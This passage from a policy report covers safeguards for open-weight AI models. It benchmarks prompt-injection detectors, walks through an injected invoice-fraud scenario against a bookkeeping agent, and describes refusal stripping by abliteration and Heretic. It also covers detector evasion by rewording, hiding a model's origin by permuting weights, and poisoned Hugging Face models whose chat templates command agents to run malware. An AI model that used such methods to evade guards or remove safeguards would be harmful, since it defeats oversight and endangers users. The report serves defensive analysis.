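Meta measured the 97.5 per cent on its own private data. Liu tested both sizes of PromptGuard 2 and thirteen other detectors on public data. To get harmless examples, he replayed the correct tool calls for each simulated task without a model and recorded what the tools returned. He then inserted attacks and replayed the calls. The table shows the percentage of injections that each of five detectors caught when he set it to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts.

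| Detector | AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) | τ-bench (customer service) | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

The detectors did best on text that resembled their training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA. They also trained it on most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and in τ-bench it caught those instructions no more often than ones it had never seen. Horizon-Labs' training data contained none of the benchmark attacks that Liu searched for, but it included instructions planted in tool results. A developer who picks a detector by its score on one benchmark may therefore get little protection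 in another application.

False alarms are also a problem, because a blocked tool result can stop the whole task. PIGuard flagged a message confirming a password change, and at its default setting it would have stopped 59.8 per cent of harmless AgentDojo tasks. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 would have stopped 2.1 per cent, and the smaller version none. Even with a low error rate, false alarms become more likely as an agent reads more tool results. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of results and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of tasks in which an agent reads 20 results will have at least one false alarm.

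Liu regards his detection rates as upper bounds because he used fixed attacks from public collections. An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can adapt to it. With an open detector such as PromptGuard 2, the attacker can download a copy and reword an injection until the detector misses it, without alerting anyone.

Detectors also cover only part of an agent's work. Mozilla.ai tested open guard models in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found that some were promising at spotting injections but left critical gaps in protecting tool calls.

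Because LlamaFirewall is separate from the model, a company can replace an outdated detector without retraining the model, but someone has to make the change. piwheels' *llamafirewall* (2025), a list of software releases updated in May 2026, dates the newest version to 29 May 2025. Companies that still use LlamaFirewall's original detector could catch more attacks on agents by switching to one of the 2026 models in Liu's tests.

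### gpt-oss-safeguard

PromptGuard 2 uses a fixed definition of an attack, while gpt-oss-safeguard applies rules that the developer writes. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples but isn't given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining it. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text to check as input, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. OpenAI lets developers decide whether and how to use the verdicts.

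OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b and 20b, by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model was right about every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3 per cent for the larger version and 43.6 for the smaller, compared with 32.5 for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 52.2 for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. This scoring is strict, since a model that judged five policies independently with 86 per cent accuracy on each would score only 47 per cent.

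OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it is slow and expensive to run on everything a service handles. OpenAI's own services use small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of the total computation in some recent launches. A small company running an open model may not want to pay for that much computation.

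Users can also trick gpt-oss-safeguard more easily than the original models. In chat tests, the 20b version resisted 51.2 per cent of attempts to make it break a standing instruction, compared with 63.9 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI advises against using it for chat, and these tests did not measure how well it works as a classifier. But a guard model reads text that an attacker may have written, and the attacker could include instructions to the guard.

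Results from outside tests are mixed. *SafePro* (2026) tested guard models on unsafe instructions to agents doing professional work. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was right 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when given rules one at a time than when given a whole policy. A developer may therefore get better results by splitting a long policy into separate checks, though each check adds to the cost.

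### A payment, step by step

An invented example shows where each check takes place. A bookkeeper runs an unmodified open-weight model as an agent on her office computer and asks it to pay the latest invoice from a printing company. The real invoice is for €480. An attacker has sent a forged email saying that the company has changed banks and that €4,800 is payable to its new account.

The agent's email tool returns the forged message, and PromptGuard 2 scans it. The message contains no command to the model and looks like ordinary business correspondence, so it may well pass. The agent then writes a call to the bank's payment tool with the new account number and the amount. AlignmentCheck compares this call with the bookkeeper's request. She asked for a payment to this supplier without giving an amount or account, so the call may look like what she wanted. Next, the host shows her the details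 and asks for approval. If she has turned off approval requests to save time, the call goes straight to the bank.

The bank checks that the access token is genuine, belongs to the firm's account and permits payments. It then rejects the order because it exceeds the €1,000 daily limit the firm has set for payments by agents. A more careful attacker would have stayed under the limit by asking for €480. The bank would then have seen that the firm had never paid this account before and asked the bookkeeper to confirm the amount and payee on her phone. EU payment rules already tie the customer's confirmation of most online payments to a specific amount and payee. The bank records the order either way, so investigators can later trace the payee's account.

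| Check | Who runs it | Can the person running the model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model's weights | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | The model's user | Yes, by deleting them |
| Approval question in the host | The model's user | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Access token and its permissions | The bank | No |
| Payment limit | The bank, at the firm's request | Only by asking the bank |
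| Confirmation of a new payee | The bank | No |
| Record of the order | The bank | No |

If a thief steals the token and uses a model without refusals, LlamaFirewall or an approval question, the first three checks are gone, but the bank still rejects the €4,800 order. It doesn't need to know which model wrote the order, or whether a model wrote it. Because the bank controls the interface to its accounts, it can enforce rules on every user, much as the provider of a hosted model can.

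The bank's checks limit the damage but don't establish what the customer intended. If the bookkeeper believes the forged email, she will confirm the payment and the bank will probably send it. Her confirmation also gives no protection if the agent can operate her phone, so she has to confirm on a device the agent can't reach. A model that is good at hacking might also find a flaw in the bank's software, so the bank has to keep its systems secure as such models spread. This is one reason the head start for defenders before GLM-5.3's release was useful.

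### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case for this kind of defence in March 2024. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that "can't be used for bad things" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property*, 2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can say whether an output is safe without knowing the context. A persuasive email asking customers to log in to their accounts may be marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. The wording can be identical, and the danger is in the link. An attacker can withhold from the model where the link leads and who will receive the email, so even a model with perfect judgement would sometimes help with an attack. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where this information is available. An email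 provider, for example, can check the link and notice that the same message has gone to thousands of strangers.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this argument, since the model's refusals depended largely on whether a request revealed a malicious purpose. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers also judge safety in context, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models, however, usually ask about dangers that don't depend on one application, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

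*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of these points but objects to a blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes care.

The case for safeguards in the model itself is strongest when someone can cause harm without using anyone else's system. A person who uses an image model at home to make sexual pictures of a classmate needs no bank, email provider or laboratory supplier. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on an April 2024 workshop, lists who could act against such images. The developer can screen the training data, hosting services can refuse models made for the purpose, applications can add filters and ways to report abuse, and social media companies can limit the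 spread. But if the person already has the model and runs it without an application's safeguards, only the developer's choice of data can make the picture harder to create. Social media companies can act only after somebody shares it, and making a sexual image of a child is a serious harm even if nobody uploads it.

Advice can also do harm without a third party having a chance to intervene. If a chat model encourages a distressed user to commit suicide, no third party sees the conversation. Someone planning a biological attack may have to buy equipment or order genetic material, which gives suppliers a chance to notice, but they have fewer chances if the plan needs only common materials. For these harms, refusal training protects people who don't try to remove it. Filtering the training data makes the missing knowledge harder to restore, although a search tool can still supply some of it.

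Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds best for agents that act through other people's systems. It is weaker for harms that a user can complete on a private computer. A developer can identify many of these harms before release by asking who else would have to cooperate for each one to occur.

### Rules that should stay adjustable

Some rules belong outside the weights even if a developer could make them permanent, because the right answer depends on who is asking and where. A question about lethal doses of a painkiller is routine from a hospital pharmacist but alarming from a fifteen-year-old. Displaying a swastika is generally lawful in the United States, but Germany bans it in most contexts. If a developer built the strictest version of every rule into the weights, the pharmacist would have a reason to fine-tune the model, which might weaken its other safeguards.

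A guard model can apply different rules without any change to the main model. In March 2026 OpenAI published teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*). They cover graphic violence and sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI presents them as a starting point and doesn't guarantee that they keep teenagers safe, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). A company can use these policies for its younger users and a different set for adults, with the same main model and guard model for both.

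Meta's *Llama Protections* likewise says that no single guardrail suits every purpose and advises developers to filter according to their users and intended use. Yet many guard models can't be adjusted this way. In a comparison by *TRACE* (2026), none of the listed versions of Meta's Llama Guard accepted user-written risk categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard and some models from NVIDIA and other developers did. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this ability in image filters by keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision changes. A filter that has only learned which pictures are usually forbidden will fail this test.

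Adjustable rules still depend on accurate information about the user. A guard model can't reliably tell from a message whether its author is a pharmacist or a teenager, and either could lie. The application has to establish who the user is, for example through a hospital login, and then select the rules that apply.

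## Hugging Face and the tracing of modified models

A guard model or a login protects only people who use the application it belongs to. The main place to look for a model without such checks is Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open-weight models. The company can't change files on other people's computers, but it can stop distributing a modified model or warn visitors about it. To do either, it has to recognise the model.

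### The main distributor

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the site, accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. The abstract gives a total of 2.2 billion downloads, while the introduction gives 1.7 billion unique downloads. Four of the researchers work at Hugging Face.

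Many people get a model from an intermediary rather than from its developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the most downloads, with 16.4 per cent of the total. It converts other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 per cent. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of such groups between the original developers and the users.

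The site has since grown to more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026, and Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia sells the processors that run most of these models, so it has a commercial reason to keep that promise and little reason to make downloading harder. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites 150,000 Qwen derivatives, but that figure includes only published ones, and nobody knows how many others exist.

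### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves up

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". All three labels mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration deletes the internal pattern on which refusals largely depend, and Heretic is a free tool that strips a model's safety training. The labelled models make up only about 0.2 per cent of the models on the site, but the count depends on uploaders labelling their models honestly.

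In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Its uploader, Audnai, still had other stripped models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. A different uploader offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

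The site's rules are open to interpretation. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas' archive of online services' terms, quotes one clause banning content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and another banning content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". A general model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but its maker may have designed it for something else, and it does not attempt to generate such code until a user asks. A model advertised for writing ransomware is much harder to defend under either clause.

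If Hugging Face reads the rules this way, an uploader can comply by changing the description. A copy of GLM-5.3 without refusals is equally useful to someone breaking into computer systems whether its page mentions attacks or research. The rule then discourages advertising to criminals, which has some value, but it doesn't limit what people can download.

Hugging Face could go further under its existing policy, which, according to ConductAtlas, lets it moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. It can remove a file, disable access to it or close the account. The policy is dated April 2025 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, so it predates the open models with strong hacking skills.

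According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion. This alerts other visitors early, but it also alerts the uploader, who can copy the files elsewhere before the company decides what to do.

Enforcement looks thin on fake nudes as well as on hacking. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the watchdog AI Forensics tested leading image tools on the site, and seven of nine produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request. Only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. Hugging Face also hosts applications that visitors can use in a browser, and it could add filters to those that run on its own servers.

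### The case for hosting stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls a model's safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns the model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of the Transformer article, reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that such models help defenders investigate flaws, but he thinks free distribution on this scale creates obvious risks.

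SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, explains that analysing a break-in means giving the model large amounts of real attack data. He advises companies to install an open model before they need it.

This is a good argument for open weights, but it is weaker for stripped weights. CAISI's tests showed that the published GLM-5.2 seldom refuses unless a request reveals a malicious purpose, so a defender can usually describe the work truthfully and get an answer. Stripped models help when a model refuses despite a truthful description, or when researchers want to study what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

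Critics answer that the benefits don't justify the risk. According to 何, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, agrees and adds that nobody can control a model after its release. Andy Arditi, whose work on refusals made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like something between full developer control and the removal of nearly every restriction.

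How much harm Hugging Face prevents by delisting a modified model depends on what a criminal would do without the file. If the model is small, they would probably run Heretic or fine-tune it at home, since refusals can be removed in minutes, so delisting it would change little. Altering a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes rented servers and some skill, so a finished version saves an attacker real work. Hugging Face would therefore prevent more harm by concentrating on refusal-stripped versions of the largest models, which are also few enough for people to review.

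Hugging Face could also restrict access without deleting anything. Users must already accept conditions before downloading Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3, but that wouldn't stop a criminal. Checking that applicants work in security would be a better test, though any approved user could still pass the file on.

### Safety information lost on the way

Most models on Hugging Face come with a model card, a document on the model's page that describes its training, performance and limits. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of January 2026. Of these, 498 had cards, but only 376 had fields about safety and only 106 mentioned an acceptable-use policy.

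Some of the 376 cards contain very little information. Chae and colleagues criticise warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" when the developer doesn't say what was tested or under what conditions the safeguards failed. Documentation was no fuller for more popular models, but it did vary by developer. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, and Qwen's used few. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't refer to it.

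Chae and colleagues argue that this information becomes separated from a model as people modify and republish it. Somebody who compresses a model may write two lines about file sizes and omit the developer's warnings. The next person to fine-tune that version then has no warnings to pass on. The study doesn't measure this loss, because it covered popular models at one moment and didn't follow model cards from parent to derivative. There are examples, however. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) points out that the LibreAGI archive lists four compressed Qwen models under the permissive Apache licence, although the base model's licence applies according to their original cards.

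Copying the original model's whole card to a modified version can be worse than leaving it out. The developer measured refusal rates on the original weights, and fine-tuning can change those rates even when the data is harmless. If the old figures stay on the new page, a company may rely on a safeguard that is gone. A useful card for a modified model would name the parent model, describe the change and list the safety tests that the modifier repeated.

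Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card along these lines and licences that include the rules on use. About 61 per cent of the models they studied have permissive licences, which leave hardly any room for such rules. They also suggest that hosting sites automatically carry forward information about a model's origins to modified versions. This would preserve the developer's warnings, but it works only if the parent model is known.

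### Four ways to find the source

The simplest evidence of a modified model's origin is the uploader's statement. A model card on Hugging Face has a field for the base model, and the site uses that field to list derivatives on the base model's page. Three other kinds of evidence come from the model files.

| Evidence | After fine-tuning | After merging | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared base model | Remains if the uploader states it | Remains if the uploader names every parent | Remains if the uploader states it |
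| Hash or signature of the file | No longer matches | No longer matches | No longer matches |
| Similarity of weights or activations | Usually remains | Usually remains if the parents share a base | Usually remains |
| Planted watermark | Mixed results | Mixed results | Mixed results |

**Declared lineage**, in which the uploader names a model's parent, costs nothing and works well when uploaders are honest, but even honest uploaders often leave it out. Because Hugging Face's own data were often incomplete, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to find details such as the parents of 2,875 popular models. A dishonest uploader can also name the wrong parent.

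Hashes and signatures identify exact copies. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, but when the hashes differ, the second file may be an unrelated model or the first one with a tiny edit.

Developers can add their identity to this record by signing the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who vouched for the file. Modifiers could extend the chain by signing a statement that one file came from another, and Chae and colleagues list signed model cards among their proposals for future work. Every modifier in the chain would have to take part, and a signature can't show that the signed statement is true. The public key also has to come from a trustworthy place. LibreAGI signs its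 catalogue but publishes the key on the same website, so anyone who took over the site could replace both. PyTorchKR advises users to save the key now.

**Fingerprints** need no cooperation from the modifier. They rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance from where pretraining left them. One can compare the same table in two models with

similarity = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ × ‖w′‖)

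Here w and w′ are the numbers in the two tables. The dot means to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results, and ‖w‖ is the table's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical tables score 1. Two unrelated tables of random numbers with 4,096 rows and columns would typically score within about 0.0002 of zero. If fine-tuning shifts a table by a tenth of its length in an unrelated direction, it still scores 0.995 against the original. An equal blend of two unrelated tables of the same length scores 0.71 against each.

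People mostly merge models that share a base, so the merged model stays close to that base. The score then identifies the base but may not show which derivatives were merged. Quantisation also has little effect on the score, because it rounds the weights without changing them much.

Someone can try to hide a model's origin by reordering the units inside a layer together with their connections. The units have no natural order, so the model gives the same answers, but the numbers sit in different positions and the simple score drops sharply. Zeng and colleagues, who proposed the HuRef fingerprint in 2023, found that the direction of the weights stayed stable through further training and designed quantities that such reordering leaves unchanged. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed REEF, which instead compares two models' internal activations on the same texts. They reported that it withstood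 repeated fine-tuning, merging and pruning.

A fingerprint can't link two models when one was merely trained on the other's answers, because they need not share any weights. It also doesn't identify who modified a model.

**Watermarks** are marks that a developer plants in a model before release. Xu and colleagues (2024) call their method an "instructional fingerprint", but it is a watermark in this sense. The developer trains the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, so an investigator can test a suspect model by prompting it, without seeing the weights. The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' tests. Cong and colleagues (2024) found that it also survived merging, whereas a mark hidden in the rounding of the weights did not.

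Other watermarks make a model's text statistically recognisable. Gloaguen and colleagues reviewed such methods for open models in 2025 and found that none of those they tested survived the usual fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. Like a refusal, a planted watermark comes from the developer's training, and later training can weaken it by accident. Its advantage over a refusal is that a modifier who doesn't know the secret prompt can't check whether the watermark is gone.

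All copies of a public release carry the same watermark. It can show that a criminal's chatbot is based on GLM-5.3, for instance, but not which of several hundred thousand downloads it came from.

Once a site knows a model's parent, it can also compare their weights. Abliteration removes the same pattern from many weight matrices, so subtracting the parent's weights from the derivative's should leave a simple, repeated difference. Hugging Face holds both files and could in principle search for such differences without relying on labels. Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove refusals, but it leaves no such regular difference. To detect that loss, the site would have to run each model and ask it harmful questions, which is expensive for the largest models.

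### After a derivative has been identified

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that attacked their users. In two of them, somebody had attached a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. An altered chat template, the script that formats each conversation, made the model begin its replies with a command to unpack and start the trojan. The other three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script.

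People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. Two days later Hugging Face had disabled all of them, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick then found one of the files on Ollama, another distribution service, and identified it by its matching SHA-256 hash. That copy showed 173 downloads. The malware stayed on the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The reports gave them the names to look for, and they had good reason to delete the files, but a person who downloaded a stripped model on purpose would ignore a similar warning.

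Uploaders also move files between sites. The image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had reuploaded many of them to Hugging Face. The reporter could identify these because two researchers at the University of Zurich had kept a list of the deleted models. If hosting sites shared such lists, along with hashes and fingerprints, each could block models that another had removed.

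Some archives are designed to withstand such removals. LibreAGI's members keep copies of models and exchange them directly through BitTorrent, so there is no central file to delete. On 30 November its catalogue held 33 items, 23 of them with refusals removed. All 33 matched the hashes of the Hugging Face originals, so the archive preserves models exactly, whether or not their refusals have been removed. Pirate Face, a similar service, promises links that "can never be taken down" (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*).

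That promise holds only while somebody with a complete copy stays online. LibreAGI gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains, which suggests that its organisers worry about losing less popular models. Delisting can therefore make an obscure derivative hard to find, and perhaps lead to its loss, but it is unlikely to do either to a stripped version of a leading model.

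A company can also offer a modified model without publishing it. Abliteration AI removed refusals from GLM-5.3 and sells access through its own servers, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Hugging Face has no file to take down, and an investigator can't compare weights, though a secret prompt might still reveal the original model. Unlike scattered downloads, this service has an operator who can see requests, refuse customers or shut it down.

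A person who removes a model's refusals at home and tells nobody leaves investigators even less evidence. Hugging Face may have a record that someone downloaded the original, as hundreds of thousands of others did, but it can't tell which of them changed it. Investigators can compare the modified weights with the original only after they obtain a copy of the modified weights, for example from a seized computer, and by then the person may already have used the model to do harm.

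## EU and US rules on who answers for a modified model

Regulators can do little about private individuals who modify a model, but the companies that train the original or sell a modified version are easier to find, and lawmakers can impose duties on either. The EU already has rules that divide these duties. In the US, the main federal rules were still proposals in early December 2026.

### Providers under the EU's AI Act

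The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives most duties for a general-purpose model to its provider. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this to mean that when a company uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the company and not the repository, even if the company is based outside the EU and charges nothing.

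Most of the duties concern documents and copyright:

| Duty | Provider | Provider with a qualifying open-source licence | Modifier who counts as a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | For the modification |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | For the modification |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | For the new data |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | For the new data |
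| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |

The AI Act's duties on dangerous behaviour apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They get no exemptions for releasing the model under an open-source licence.

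A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class because it is less capable than the most advanced models. But the European Commission won't accept the provider's safeguards, such as trained refusals, as a reason to exclude a model.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from one base, so by this standard they are the same model, and any duties for GLM-5.2 would continue through the training that more than doubled its exploitation score. Different rules apply when someone else does the training. If customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's interface, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Publishing the weights therefore affects legal responsibility as well as technical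 control.

### The test for modifiers

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

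Modifiers may not know that figure, because many developers keep it secret. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. The 10²³ figure is the amount of computation above which the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose.

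A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, including risk assessment.

A modifier below the threshold may still have other duties, because the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems. For example, a company that builds a modified model into a recruitment tool may be the provider of an AI system.

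The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so one could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it takes. However, the European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original computation. A modifier accused of breaking the rules could cite that statement in its defence.

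### A model with 70 billion weights

For most large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computation C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out the corrections.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights takes the same number of operations per token, so someone who does this passes the threshold only by training on more than 5 trillion tokens.

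| Change to the model | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on specialised papers | 300 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers of 500 tokens each | 50,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.000001% |
| Deleting the refusal pattern | None | Almost none | Almost 0% |

Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 17,000, or 260 if the lower fallback value applies. At $2 an hour for an H100 processor running at half its top speed, this fine-tuning would cost about $140, and reaching the threshold about $2.4 million.

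The formula measures how much training a modifier did, but training on harmful answers takes the same computation per token as training on recipes. A company that trained the model on 6 trillion tokens of text in European languages and then carefully repeated its safety training would become a provider, even if the new model refused harmful requests as reliably as the old one. Someone who removed the refusals using little computation would not become a provider.

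Selling a stripped model does not change this calculation. Abliteration AI, which removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 and charges for access, would probably be far below the threshold if it offered its service in the EU. A hobbyist above the threshold might still fall outside the rules, because the AI Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor hours. Under the European Commission's assumptions for the same type of processor, this comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Act would not presume that the model poses systemic risk unless other computation that counts toward the threshold, such as generating training data, nearly tripled the total. Yet OpenAI thought it worth testing whether the model could help with biological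 weapons.

### Why the Commission set a high threshold

The European Commission compares modified models with other products, which can count as new under EU rules after an important change to their performance, purpose or type, but not after a smaller one. It expects a model that someone has trained this much further to differ enough that authorities and other companies need new documentation. The modifier will also have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant.

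A fixed computation threshold would treat large and small models differently, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. The Commission therefore set the threshold as a share of the computation used to train the original model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of that amount, calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", and may change it as the market develops. It also wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without much paperwork.

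That last reason is strong, since most published derivatives are probably harmless. The Commission would have to lower the threshold from a third of the original computation to about 0.002 per cent to cover the fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Many ordinary business projects would then need legal advice, while people who strip refusals with 100 examples would still be exempt, so no compute threshold can separate the two groups.

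The Commission gives another reason that bears more directly on safety. It says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is reasonable for refusals, since experiments have repeatedly shown that a little fine-tuning removes them. A developer of a systemic-risk model who assesses only the published version would be ignoring a predictable result of publishing it.

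But if the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, its provider doesn't have to assess such risks, and neither does anyone who modifies it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models then make nobody responsible for checking whether the modified model still refuses. By the estimate above, derivatives of gpt-oss are in this position unless the Commission designates the model.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require them to reduce a risk or recall a model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall can withdraw a hosted model from use, but for an open-weight model it can only stop the provider from distributing more copies.

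### What a licence can require

A developer can also use the licence to set rules for people who modify the model, but the choice of licence affects whether the developer gets the AI Act's open-source exemptions. For these exemptions, the European Commission requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that permits only research, or that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for the model.

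The Commission still accepts licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A licence could therefore forbid using the model to attack power stations. The developer can also verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as the check doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country of origin.

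A term that forbids removing the model's refusals is more doubtful. The Commission defines the right to modify as the freedom to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions", and the safety terms it accepts restrict only how the model is used. A developer who added such a term would probably risk losing the exemptions. A model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for the exemptions, so its developer could add the term freely.

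Safety terms can also disappear when people pass a model on. The Commission generally expects an open licence to let people who modify a model distribute their versions under different terms, even proprietary ones. A developer can prevent this with a share-alike clause, which requires every later version to carry the same or comparable terms. Most popular open models use permissive licences, which have no such clause.

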